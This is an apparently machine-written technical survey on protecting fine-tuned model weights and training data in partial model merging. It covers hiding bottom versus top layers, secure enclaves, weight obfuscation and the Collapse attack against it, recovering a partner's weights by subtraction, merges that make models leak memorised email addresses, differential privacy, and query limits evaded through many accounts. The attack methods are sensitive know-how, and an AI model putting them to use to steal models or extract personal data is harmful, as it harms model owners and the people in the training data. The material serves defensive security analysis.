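| 2 | 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The lowest average is 0.04, so the participant shares two layers and keeps the third private. This seems sensible because the benefit of sharing the second layer is greater than the leakage, while sharing the third would cause about twice as much leakage as benefit.

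The formula is flawed because it takes an average. A layer that leaks more than it brings still improves the score if its excess leakage is below the average for the layers before it. Suppose the second layer's gain were 0.3 instead of 0.4. It would then leak 0.06 more than it brings, and a careful owner would keep it private. But the average over two layers would be 0.09, which is lower than the 0.12 for one layer, so an owner following the formula would still share it.

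Summing the terms without dividing by $L$ would fix this and also allow the option of sharing nothing, which scores zero. In the original example, the total for two layers is 0.08, which is worse than zero, so the participant would do better to stay out of the merge. The published formula can't give this result because it divides by the number of layers.

The formula takes a single number, $\phi_l$, for each layer, but how much a shared layer reveals depends on what else the attacker has. In the clone experiments on DTD with ViT-B/16, the victim's shared part raised clone accuracy by about six percentage points for an attacker with nothing else, and by 76 points for one that knew the structure. The formula is therefore probably most useful as a checklist of factors to weigh.

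### Which layers to keep

Some of the best evidence on which layers to hide comes from language models. A hospital or bank may want to run a vendor's model on its own machines so that it can keep its data in-house and fine-tune the model, but the vendor doesn't want to hand over the whole model. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes SOLID, in which the vendor locks a few layers inside secure hardware and leaves the rest open. SOLID locks the bottom layers, nearest the input, whereas earlier work had often locked the top layers, nearest the output.

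In *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) called an earlier version of the method SCARA. The attack is much the same in both versions. The attacker collects the victim model's answers to many questions, fills the hidden layers with random weights, and trains the copy until it gives similar answers. The team tried three variants. One retrains the entire model, one retrains only the hidden layers, and one trains a stand-in to reproduce the hidden layers' outputs.

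The table gives the ratio of the copy's benchmark score to the victim's, averaged over six groups of abilities, for the variant that retrains everything. A copy that scores 20 where the victim scores 50 has a ratio of 40%. A lower ratio means better protection.

| Model | Hidden layers, bottom design | Hidden layers, top design | Ratio, bottom hidden | Ratio, top hidden | Ratio, everything hidden |
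|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 2 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

The two models with 7 billion parameters give the fairest comparison, because both designs hide exactly one layer. On Llama2-7B, hiding the last layer left the attacker with 86.5% of the model's ability, while hiding a bottom layer left 25.3%. On Llama2-70B, SOLID hides 2.5% of the parameters (two layers) according to the results table, but 1.25% according to the text. A separate test on that model compared hiding the bottom two layers with hiding the last two, and hiding the bottom two again gave much better protection.

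The attacker got even less than the 25% figure suggests. On Llama2-7B, the copy scored zero in mathematics and programming. It kept 53% of the victim's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but MMLU is multiple choice with four options, so this may be little better than guessing. When the last layer was hidden instead, the copy reached 110% of the victim's MMLU score.

More data didn't help the attacker much against SOLID either. When Huang and colleagues increased the attack dataset from 51,000 examples to 500,000, the ratio rose by half a percentage point, to 25.8%. With the top layer hidden instead, it rose from 86.5% to 96.9%.

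Hiding the top layers can work if the owner hides enough of them. Another design in the comparison hid everything above the first six layers and added noise to the outputs. Its ratio on Llama2-7B was 24.4%, about the same as SOLID's, but it hid 26 layers, while SOLID hid one. Hiding that many is a serious drawback for a customer who wants to fine-tune the model. Even with SOLID, going from one hidden layer to five cut the accuracy that customers could reach in mathematics from 29% to 21%.

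All of these results are for an attacker who starts the hidden layers from random weights. In the last column of the table, the attacker has to train an entire language model from scratch on 51,000 examples. It would be easier to take another open model and train it on the victim's answers. So when Huang and colleagues conclude that SOLID protects as well as hiding everything, they are comparing it with protection measured against a rather weak attack. The gap between top and bottom is more informative, because both designs faced the same attacker.

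### Why the bottom layers are harder to replace

The likely reason is that errors near the input pass through more layers. Each open layer was trained to work with the exact output of the layers below it. If the attacker's replacement for layer 1 is slightly wrong, layer 2 gets unfamiliar input and its output is further off, and the error keeps growing through the layers above. A replacement for the last layer receives correct inputs and only has to learn to turn them into answers, with no later layers to amplify its errors.

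Huang and colleagues tested this by hiding one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, starting from the bottom. The copy's ratio stayed near 20% until about the fourteenth of the 32 layers, so hiding layer 10 works about as well as hiding layer 1. They call the point where the ratio starts to rise the transition layer. In Mistral-7B it was around layer 24. In the smaller Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only hiding the first pair of layers gave good protection. Hiding the bottom layers is therefore a loose rule, because how far up an owner can go without losing protection depends on the model.

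The team also offers a mathematical argument for the transition layer. It uses a simplified transformer in which each layer only mixes information between tokens (the words or word pieces of the input):

$$\varphi(X) = X + \text{softmax}(\cdots)\,X$$

Each row of $X$ is the list of numbers for one token. Split these numbers into a part that all tokens have in common and a part that differs between them. In this model, each layer doubles the common part but multiplies the differences by at most $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ is below 1. After enough layers the common part swamps the differences, every token ends up with the same numbers, and the model can no longer tell one word from another. If the hidden layer sits at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way up, the proof shows that this collapse happens whenever

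$$\alpha < \alpha^* = \log_2 \frac{2}{1+\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.415, so an error in the first 41.5% of the layers is fatal, while an error in a later layer may not be.

The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem, though, because the proof has a gap. The doubling applies to correct weights as much as to wrong ones, so the victim's own model would collapse too, unless its weights belong to a rare set for which the common part is exactly zero. The proof excludes that set as negligible, but a working model would have to be in it. Real transformers also do other kinds of processing between the mixing steps, and the proof assumes infinite depth, which they don't have.

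A year before SOLID, the same team (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called EX-Priv in *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* and found that hiding a single well-chosen layer of Llama2-7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32. SOLID adds a way to decide how many layers are enough without running the attack each time. The owner fills the candidate layers with random weights and measures how wrong the model's answers are before any training. The larger this initial error, the worse the attacker's copy usually turns out, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98 on four models. The owner then hides the fewest bottom layers that make the initial error large enough.

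The shortcut failed on OPT-350M, a much smaller language model. The correlation fell to about −0.33, and the best layers to hide were in the middle. The same could happen if someone applies SOLID to merging, because the CLIP image networks in the clone experiments are even smaller.

### Partial merging hides the other end

In the partial merges that Wu and colleagues studied, participants share the bottom layers of the model and keep the top layers private, which gave weak protection in the SOLID experiments. But the two situations differ in several ways, so the SOLID results alone don't justify advising participants to share the top and keep the bottom private instead.

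| | SOLID | Partial merging |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | A whole language model | What fine-tuning added to a public base model |
| What the owner hides | One or two layers at the bottom | By default, the top quarter |
| Where the attacker's substitute starts | Random weights | The base model's weights, if the attacker knows the structure |
| What the attacker has of the other layers | The victim's exact layers | The victim's exact layers or the merged ones |
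| Queries or training examples | 51,000 or more | About 100 |

The attacker's starting point is probably the most important of these. SOLID works because a bottom layer is hard to train from scratch. In a merge, the attacker can instead copy the base model's bottom layers, which are already close to the victim's. The remaining error still passes through all the layers above, but it may be too small to degrade the stolen model much.

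Participants also have a practical reason to keep their top layers private. A participant that kept only its bottom layers would have to send its last layers to be merged, and these might not be compatible with other participants' layers because their tasks have different sets of possible answers.

A fairly simple experiment could compare keeping the top layers private with keeping the bottom layers private. Researchers could merge several models fine-tuned from the same base, using the same method twice, and keep the top three layers private in one version and the bottom three in the other. They would attack each version with the same query images, starting the substitute layers from random weights in one run and from the base model in another. They would then report the clone's accuracy alongside that of the merged model, the untuned base model and the clone before training. If keeping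 the bottom layers private protects better only when the attacker starts from random weights, SOLID's advice doesn't carry over to merging. The merged models' accuracy would matter too, since an arrangement that resists cloning is no use if it ruins the merged model.

Federated schemes such as FedPer and LG-FedAvg already keep either the first or the last layers local, though not to prevent theft. In split training, clients commonly keep the first layers and send their outputs to the server. According to *Model Rake*, which proposes a defence for this arrangement, a hostile server can use those outputs to train replacements for the clients' layers. SOLID's attackers had access to the same kind of outputs but had almost no success, with a ratio of 22.4% on Llama2-70B. Keeping the first layers private has evidently not been enough in every kind of network.

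### What the public base model gives away

Research on secure hardware gives a better idea of what happens when the attacker can start from a public model. Running a whole model inside the sealed part of a processor can make it about 50 times slower, so designers began sealing only some layers. *No Privacy Left Outside* tested five such designs in 2023 on image classifiers that their owners had fine-tuned from public models.

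The attacker in these tests downloads the public model, swaps in any of the victim's layers that are exposed, and fine-tunes the result on the victim's answers to queries. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the training set, and the victim's model returns only labels, without probabilities. The table shows the stolen models' accuracy relative to that of models the attacker could build when the hardware protected everything. The figures are averages over twelve combinations of network and dataset.

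| What the hardware protects | Accuracy of the stolen model, relative to full protection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28× |
| The first four layers | 4.03× |
| The last layer | 3.92× |
| A random fifth of the layers, with the others rescaled | 3.76× |
| Everything | 1.00× |

Hiding a few layers at either end was hardly better than hiding nothing. In one of the twelve cases, a network trained on CIFAR-100, the stolen model scored 15% under full protection, 70% with the last layer hidden, and 78% with the first four hidden. The unprotected model itself scored 82%.

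Hiding the bottom layers had no advantage here. Hiding the last layer gave better protection in seven of the twelve cases, and hiding the first four layers gave better protection in the other five, despite hiding more layers. This fits the idea that SOLID's advantage depends on the attacker lacking a good starting point. But the networks were also small image classifiers of an older type, so the base model may not be the whole explanation.

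Hiding more layers would help, but nobody could say in advance how many. To match full protection, the owner of an AlexNet model had to protect 100% of the computation on two datasets but only 39% on two others. *No Privacy Left Outside* found no pattern that would let an owner predict the figure without running the attack. In the layer sweep for merged models, the safe split also varied by task, falling at layer 6 for one and layer 1 for the other.

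The underlying problem is that owners fine-tune the entire model on private data before deciding which layers to hide. By then, training has changed every layer, so any layer they expose carries some of what the model learned. *No Privacy Left Outside* reverses this order with a method called TEESlice. The owner leaves the public model unchanged, adds small private pieces to it, and trains only those. The exposed part is then the public model, which the attacker already had. Models stolen under TEESlice were on average only 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen under full protection, and the owner's model lost no accuracy.

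Training only the private layers doesn't suit merging, because the participant's shared layers stay identical to the base model's and their task vector is zero. The participant gives nothing away but also contributes nothing to the merge. The same changes that make a shared layer worth merging make it useful to a thief. A participant could try to get around this by training the shared layers only on data it doesn't mind exposing and the private layers on the rest. How well that works would depend on how much of the data is harmless.

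### Disguising the exposed layers

Newer designs for secure hardware scramble nearly all the weights before exposing them. The sealed part of the processor disguises a weight matrix $W$ as $\widetilde W$ and sends it to the fast, unprotected part of the machine, which multiplies the input $X$ by $\widetilde W$. The sealed part then converts the result back into $XW$. This is only worthwhile if disguising and converting take much less computation than doing the multiplication in the sealed part, so the disguise has to be simple.

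Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven of these designs in September 2026 and found that all of them use some combination of four operations. They can all be written as

$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

Here $S$ changes a few individual entries, and $L$ adds a table with a simple structure (low rank, like the adapters described earlier). $D$ multiplies each column by its own number, and $\Pi$ shuffles the columns. Most of the designs use only one of the four.

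None of these operations hides a column's direction very well, and the attacker can use the base model to work out which directions to look for. Take a base model with the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and suppose fine-tuning changes the first to (3.1, 4.0). The disguise doubles it to (6.2, 8.0) and moves it to another position. The attacker compares the disguised column with each column of the base model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. The results are 0.9999 and 0.02, so the disguised column clearly matches the first. The attacker then finds the multiple of (3, 4) that fits best, about 2.02, and divides the disguised column by it to get roughly (3.06, 3.95). This is very close to the victim's secret column, and a little fine-tuning can correct the length.

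The low-rank addition $L$ is harder to remove, but one of the usual precautions helps the attacker. Devices change the disguise every few rounds to limit how long anyone can study one version, and each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. The attack, called Collapse, takes some columns from two views and counts how many independent directions they contain together. When $L$ has rank 2, two sets of 32 columns from the same part of $W$ contain 36 directions. If three of the columns don't match, the count is 39. By swapping columns and recounting, the attacker works out which columns belong together. Four views lined up this way are enough to calculate $L$ and subtract it.

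The attacker in this work, like a participant in a merge, is honest-but-curious and has the public base model. It can also collect labelled examples, up to 1% of the size of the original training set. Zhou and colleagues report that Collapse produced accurate copies of models protected by the earlier designs, including three presented at leading conferences in 2025. They count an attack on a classifier as successful if the copy comes within five percentage points of the victim's accuracy, which is a stricter and steadier test than beating a merged model.

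Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns together and disturbs the rows, so that a column no longer keeps its direction. On four models, including two small Qwen language models, it reduced the copies' accuracy, on average, to the level an attacker could reach without seeing any weights. However, they tested it only against the version of Collapse they had built to break the older disguises, and they don't claim it would work against a version adapted to the new one.

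## Hiding the shared layers and training data from other participants

A participant in a partial merge has to send its shared part somewhere, but the other participants don't need to see it. The trusted merging entity that Wu and colleagues recommend would collect the shared parts, combine them and return only the merged result.

The entity itself still sees every shared part. Cryptography and secure hardware can prevent this, but they can't stop participants from working backwards from the merged result, which sometimes contains enough information to reconstruct a shared part exactly.

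### Merging without showing anyone the weights

In secure aggregation, participants disguise their weights with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds everything up. *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025), a method for fine-tuning language models jointly, shows how this works for adapters. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number for every weight. One of the two adds it to its own change and the other subtracts it. For a single weight and three participants, the result could look like this:

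| Participant | Real change | Random numbers added | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.20 | +5 − 2 = 3 | 3.20 |
| Victim | 0.30 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 2.30 |
| Third participant | 0.10 | +2 − 7 = −5 | −4.90 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The server learns the sum of the participants' weight changes, which is all it needs for task arithmetic. But the sum hides one participant's change to a weight only if others also contribute to that weight. In *Federated Sketching LoRA*, participants can train different columns of an adapter, and if only one trains a given column, the server sees that column's changes exactly. The same would happen in a partial merge if only one participant shared its tenth layer.

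Secure aggregation also rules out merging methods that require access to the individual models. In *Is Aggregation the Only Choice?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a form of federated learning in which the server shuffles whole layers between clients' models instead of averaging them. They acknowledge that it can't use secure aggregation, and suggest that clients swap some layers among themselves before uploading. This hides the models from the server but gives clients each other's exact layers, so it is unsuitable if the other clients are the threat.

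Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports timings for three clients fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. Each client sends an encrypted adapter of 24.8 million numbers, and the clients decrypt the total together. This took 11.33 seconds per round with no loss of accuracy, and 68 seconds for 100 million numbers. The nine shared layers of ViT-B/32 contain about 64 million numbers, so a partial merge of three such models should take about a minute at most. At the same rate, merging every weight of a language model with 7 billion parameters would take about 80 minutes, which is acceptable for a merge that happens only once.

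*FedShield-LLM* (2025) also encrypts adapters, but first sets some of their weights to zero so that there is less to send and less to attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that computing on encrypted data is still inefficient at the scale of large language models. This inefficiency matters for running a whole model under encryption, but task arithmetic only requires addition and multiplication by $\lambda$.

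Secure hardware can take the place of the trusted entity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that use keys built into the chip to encrypt any data leaving them. Before sending anything, a remote user can check that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected program. Participants could therefore agree on a merging program, confirm that the enclave runs it, and send their shared parts encrypted. According to *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025), this protection holds even if an attacker breaches the machine's main operating system. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) examines a version for federated learning that isolates whole virtual machines.

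Whether enclaves can handle large models is less clear. *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2025) says that most current solutions use ordinary processors with too few resources for large language models, and *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that enclaves can't yet meet the demands of large-scale use. But merging models needs far less computation than running one, so these limits should matter less for merging.

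| Arrangement | Who could still see a participant's shared part | Merging methods it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted entity | The entity | Any | One party can copy everyone's shared layers |
| Secure aggregation | Nobody, unless the server and all the other participants collude | Sums and averages | The random numbers don't cancel if a participant drops out |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody, unless the parties that hold the key misuse it | Mainly sums and averages | Seconds to minutes of extra computation |
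| Secure hardware | Nobody, unless someone breaks the hardware | Any | Special processors, and trust in their manufacturer |

### Recovering the victim's layers by subtraction

In all four arrangements, participants normally receive the merged shared part, because they need it to run their models. With two participants and plain task arithmetic, either can therefore recover the other's shared part by the same subtraction that works for a full merge.

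If a weight is 1.00 in the base model and 1.25 after merging with $\lambda = 0.5$, the two participants' changes must add up to 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.50. The attacker knows its own change was 0.20, so the victim's change was 0.30 and the victim's weight is 1.30. By repeating this for every shared weight, the attacker recovers the victim's shared part without seeing the upload. The cryptography still works as designed, revealing only the sum, but with two participants, either one can subtract its own change from the sum to get the other's.

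The same calculation works for each round of federated fine-tuning, with the current global model in place of the base model. If the participants train only adapters, the attacker recovers the victim's entire contribution to that round.

Keeping $\lambda$ secret probably wouldn't help much. If the attacker changed a weight by 0.20, the victim left it alone, and the merged weight moved by 0.10, then $\lambda$ must be 0.5. The attacker doesn't know which weights the victim left alone, but when the two tasks are unrelated, the victim's changes should mostly average out over millions of weights. The attacker can then estimate

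$$\lambda \approx \frac{(\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_0)\cdot \tau_a}{\tau_a \cdot \tau_a}$$

where $\tau_a$ is the attacker's task vector for the shared layers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. $\lambda$ is often easy to guess anyway. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, used 0.3 for every merge by task arithmetic.

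With a third participant, the attacker learns only the sum of the other two participants' changes. Using the changes from the secure aggregation example, the merged weight is 1.30 and that sum is 0.40, which could be 0.30 plus 0.10 or 0.90 plus −0.50. But if the third participant tells the attacker that its change was 0.10, the victim's must have been 0.30. In general, the other participants can work out the victim's change if they all pool what they know. A company that joins a three-party merge under two names can do this alone.

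*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* argues that, with secure aggregation, anything a local model memorises before aggregation poses no privacy risk. With three clients, as in the paper's timing test, this is true only if no two collude. Larger groups are safer, but according to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), federations of hospitals or data centres usually have only 5 to 10 clients.

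Changes in membership can expose a participant even without collusion. Suppose the third participant leaves and the other two merge the same models again. The merged weight falls from 1.30 to 1.25, and anyone with both versions can divide the difference by $\lambda$ to get the departed participant's change of 0.10. Participants could avoid this by retraining their models before each merge, so that the difference mixes several changes.

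An attacker that can't isolate the victim's task vector can still remove its own from the merged model. This leaves a merge of the other participants' models, which should resemble the victim's model more closely than the full merge does. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, attackers without the victim's shared part used the merged shared part unchanged, so an attacker that took this step might do better than those results suggest.

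A merging entity could prevent subtraction by never releasing the merged weights. Lu and colleagues assume such an arrangement, where a trusted third party merges the models and participants can only query the result. In a partial merge, the entity would run the merged layers itself and send each participant the layers' output. The hospitals would then have to send their scans to the entity, though they adopted merging to avoid that kind of sharing.

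### Merging methods that aren't simple sums

Some merging methods do more than add up task vectors, so an attacker can't always reverse them exactly. Guo and colleagues describe two common ones, TIES and DARE. TIES discards each participant's smallest changes, chooses the sign with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE drops changes at random.

TIES still reveals a lot when there are only two participants. The table shows what an attacker who knows the method can work out about a single weight after dividing the merged change by $\lambda$.

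| Attacker's change | Victim's change | Merged change | What the attacker can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.25 | The victim's change is +0.30 |
| Discarded | +0.30 | +0.30 | The victim's change is +0.30 |
| +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 | The victim's change is −0.30 |
| +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.20 | Either TIES discarded the victim's change, or it was negative and smaller than 0.20 |
| +0.20 | Discarded | +0.20 | The same |

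The attacker recovers every change except those that TIES removed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, TIES removed 80% of each participant's changes. It removes the small ones because they are supposed to matter least, so the remaining 20% may include most of what's worth stealing. DARE has a similar weakness if the attacker knows which of its own changes survived. Any method that keeps the merged model good at the victim's task has to preserve much of what the victim's model learned.

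With more participants, these methods make it harder to separate one contribution from the rest. They also make secure aggregation harder to use, because TIES has to compare the signs of the participants' parameter changes before averaging them, but secure hardware doesn't have this problem.

### When the victim serves its merged model

Hiding the victim's shared part, $S_v$, has a more basic limit. If the victim offers its merged model, $S_m + P_v$, to customers, every participant already has the product's exact early layers, because every participant received $S_m$. An attacker only has to replace the private part and doesn't need $S_v$. This is an inference from how partial merging works, and Wu and colleagues did not test it in their main experiments.

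The published experiments attacked the victim's model as it was before merging. An attacker with only $S_m$ was therefore trying to imitate one model using the early layers of another, which may partly explain its poor results. If it attacked the merged model instead, its layers would match the target's exactly.

A perfect clone of the merged model would count as a failure under the study's rule because it would match the merged model's accuracy, not exceed it. It would still be a complete copy of the product the victim sells.

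In a two-party merge, the attacker might obtain a better model than the one being served. It could train a substitute private part against the served model, then replace $S_m$ with the $S_v$ it had recovered by subtraction. The victim's real private part was trained to work with $S_v$, so the result could come close to the victim's pre-merge model, which is more accurate than the merged one.

Hiding $S_v$ therefore helps most when the owner serves its pre-merge model and uses the merged one only internally. An owner that serves the merged model has to rely on restricting access to it.

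### Training data that leaks through the merge

Protecting the training data helps prevent model cloning and also protects the people whose records it contains. An attacker can clone the model by querying it with leaked records, even scans without their diagnoses.

*The Federation Strikes Back* reviews attacks in which a server reconstructs clients' data from the updates they send during training. Participants can attempt these attacks too, because they see the global model change and control what they upload. Updates that cover many training steps reveal less, since the server sees the model only before and after those steps. A single merge at the end of training should be harder to exploit for the same reason.

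In the two 2025 attacks that tamper with the merge, a participant contributes a language model trained to comply with requests for personal data. The merged model also complies with these requests, and it retains what another participant's model has memorised.

Lu and colleagues tested this on five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They made each victim's model memorise 200 pairs of names and email addresses, then trained it to refuse requests for personal information. Before merging, the models leaked at most 3.5% of the addresses. After merging, they leaked 41.5–76% of the addresses from a public collection of Enron emails and 12.5–88.5% of a set of invented ones. This happened even though the attacker could only query the merged model and a trusted third party did the merging.

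These rates are probably higher than an ordinary merge would produce, because the victims' models were deliberately trained to memorise the records. In tests on one of the models, adding a third model to the merge reduced the share of postal addresses the attacker recovered from 47.5–65% to 35.5–49.5%. The third model was the unmodified base model, so the test shows the effect of dilution but not of another participant's training.

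Guo and colleagues found smaller effects on four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. In their scenario, the victim downloads the malicious model from a public website and merges it into its own chatbot. On the Enron data, the best attack recovered 11–20% of the personal details before merging and 20–32% after. On another dataset, the rates changed little, from 3–8% to 5–8%.

They also tested whether the attacker could tell which texts the victim had trained on, using a score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. After merging, the score rose from 52 or less to between 58 and 80 in eleven of twelve cases, and fell in the twelfth. A cloner could use this to pick good queries from a large set of candidates.

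Neither study found a defence that works. Lu and colleagues tested only one, training the victim's model to refuse, and neither of the two training methods they tried still worked after the merge. Guo and colleagues tested none, but they suggest pruning the model to remove the malicious behaviour and ask public websites to review uploads. In their experiments, TIES leaked more than the other merging methods, so a participant that chooses it to make subtraction harder may make this attack easier.

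Lu and colleagues also argue that whoever does the merging can't detect the attack by checking the merged model's skills, but their results only partly support this. One merged model kept almost all of the malicious model's original programming ability, but another fell from 37% to 6% on the same programming test, which anyone checking carefully should notice.

Inspecting each contribution before merging would be better. *The Federation Strikes Back* describes servers that filter out suspicious updates, but with secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum and can't tell which participant sent what. An enclave could run the checks and still keep the weights secret.

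### What noise and differential privacy protect

Differential privacy takes a different approach by limiting how much a model can depend on any single training record. Liu and colleagues apply it to merging. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set $S$ of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

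A small $\varepsilon$ means the model would have been almost as likely without any one patient's scan. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 4$ by up to about 55, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Training achieves this by limiting how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise.

The guarantee of differential privacy covers anything someone later computes from the model without using the private data again. Merging therefore can't weaken it, even if another participant's contribution is malicious. This makes differential privacy a promising defence against the attacks Lu and Guo describe, although neither study tested it.

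Liu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each record belongs to only one participant, which may not be true in practice. If two hospitals train on the same patient's scan, each with $\varepsilon = 4$, the combined guarantee for that scan can weaken to $\varepsilon = 8$. The guarantee also applies to one record at a time, so a patient with several scans gets less protection than the stated $\varepsilon$ suggests. Finally, the study sets $\delta$ to one divided by the number of records, which is loose enough that a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the guarantee.

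This kind of privacy also reduces accuracy. With ViT-B/32 and $\varepsilon = 4$, models trained separately on eight tasks averaged 79.7%, but merging them by task arithmetic lowered the average to 54.2%. Part of the drop comes from ordinary interference between tasks, but the accuracy tables don't show how much because they don't include merges without noise.

Liu and colleagues blame the rest on two effects of the noise. It moves each model farther from the base model, and it makes the model more sensitive to changes in its weights. They estimate the harm from merging as

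$$\text{increase in error} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{sensitivity} \times (\text{distance moved})^2$$

so doubling the distance between a participant's model and the merged one roughly quadruples the harm. Their method, DP-Merging, trains models to tolerate small changes in their weights and penalises them for moving away from the base model. It raised the average for task arithmetic to 58.1%. With TIES, it raised the average from 46.1% to 52.2% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and from 62.0% to 66.7% at $\varepsilon = 8$.

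Some participants would still have been better off not merging. On the texture dataset DTD, eleven of the twelve merged ViT-B/32 models scored below the 43.9% that *FusionBench* reports for the untuned base model.

These methods don't guarantee protection against cloning. Differential privacy hides what the model learned from any one record, but a cloner wants what it learned from all of them together. A hospital could add a little noise to the average blood pressure of 10,000 patients and publish it without revealing any one patient's reading, and the average would still be accurate enough to use. A skill that a model learns from thousands of scans can survive the noise in the same way.

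*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* tests adding noise to the adapter of a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B after training. This is simpler than differential privacy but gives no formal guarantee. The paper's memorisation score measures how closely the model reproduces records that appeared ten times in its training data.

| Amount of noise | Memorisation score | Accuracy on medical questions |
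|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | 55.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.288 | 55.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.099 | 54.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.011 | 51.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.001 | 38.4% |

At a noise level of 0.02, memorisation falls by two thirds while accuracy drops by only 1.2 percentage points. The base model accounts for part of that accuracy, so the drop is a larger share of what fine-tuning added than of the total. Still, a thief would probably accept the noisy model. The owner would need much more noise to make the model useless to a thief, and that would also ruin its contribution to the merge.

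An owner could add noise only to the copy it shares and keep a clean model for its own use. The attacker would then get only the noisy copy, but might compensate for some of the damage by training the substitute layers. Adding fresh noise at every merge would be a mistake if the underlying weights stay the same, because an attacker could halve the noise by averaging four copies.

DP-Merging might even help a cloner, because it keeps every fine-tuned layer, including the private ones, close to the base model, where a well-informed attacker starts. The attacker could also steal a working copy without violating differential privacy. If the attacker's only access to the victim's data is through the protected model, the clone is just another computation on that model's weights and answers, so the guarantee also covers the clone and the patients' records stay protected.

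## Limiting query access

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, ModelPirate learned to imitate the victim's private layers from the answers to about 100 queries. An owner whose shared part has already leaked can still restrict who queries its model and how often.

Even if the victim refuses every query, a participant with suitable labelled images may still be able to clone the model by training the missing layers on them, as in the "model completion" attack. But the participant then learns from its own data rather than from the victim's private part of the model.

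### Six limits, and the identities they rely on

| Limit | How it works | What it assumes about the attacker's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Barring other participants | The owner refuses queries from anyone in the merge | The owner can recognise a participant, even one that asks through a customer |
| Authenticated access | Only approved users can send queries | Users are who they claim to be and don't pass answers on |
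| Fixed query budget | Each account gets a set number of answers in total | Each party has one account |
| Rate limit | Each account gets a set number of answers per hour or day | Each party has one account and can't wait |
| Rising cost | Each further query costs more money or computing time | Each party has one account and needs more answers than a genuine user |
| Pattern detection | Software flags queries that resemble theft | If it checks accounts separately, each party has one; if it checks them together, it assumes nothing about identity |

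Prediction services typically charge per query, according to Zhao and colleagues. An owner could raise the price as use increases, or require users to do some computation for each query. Asokan's *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* cites a scheme of the second kind, calibrated proof of work, in which the user's computer has to solve a puzzle to get an answer.

Suppose the first query costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. An attacker that needs 10,000 answers pays about $500,000, but one that needs only 100 pays $50.50, or $5.50 if it splits its queries evenly among ten accounts. A rising price therefore seriously hinders cloning a model from scratch but barely hinders a well-informed participant in a merge. Asokan concludes that current methods of slowing or detecting extraction are not effective.

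One party can easily hold many accounts on a commercial AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of under 700 per account. The laboratories allegedly trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). All these figures come from the accuser, but they suggest that a limit per account is a weak defence. In another campaign that Anthropic reported, each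 account sent only about six requests a day. At that pace, 17 accounts could collect ModelPirate's 100 answers in a day.

### Why a hundred queries can be enough

A query budget that stops someone from cloning a whole model may not protect a model that is only partly private, because the attacker has fewer weights to fit. With the first nine layers of ViT-B/32 frozen, ModelPirate fits about 21 million weights instead of 85 million.

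That difference can't be the whole explanation, because a hundred answers to a ten-class problem contain only 1,000 numbers, far too few to determine 21 million weights. The best-informed attackers succeeded because they started from the base model's layers, while uninformed attackers failed with the same number of queries.

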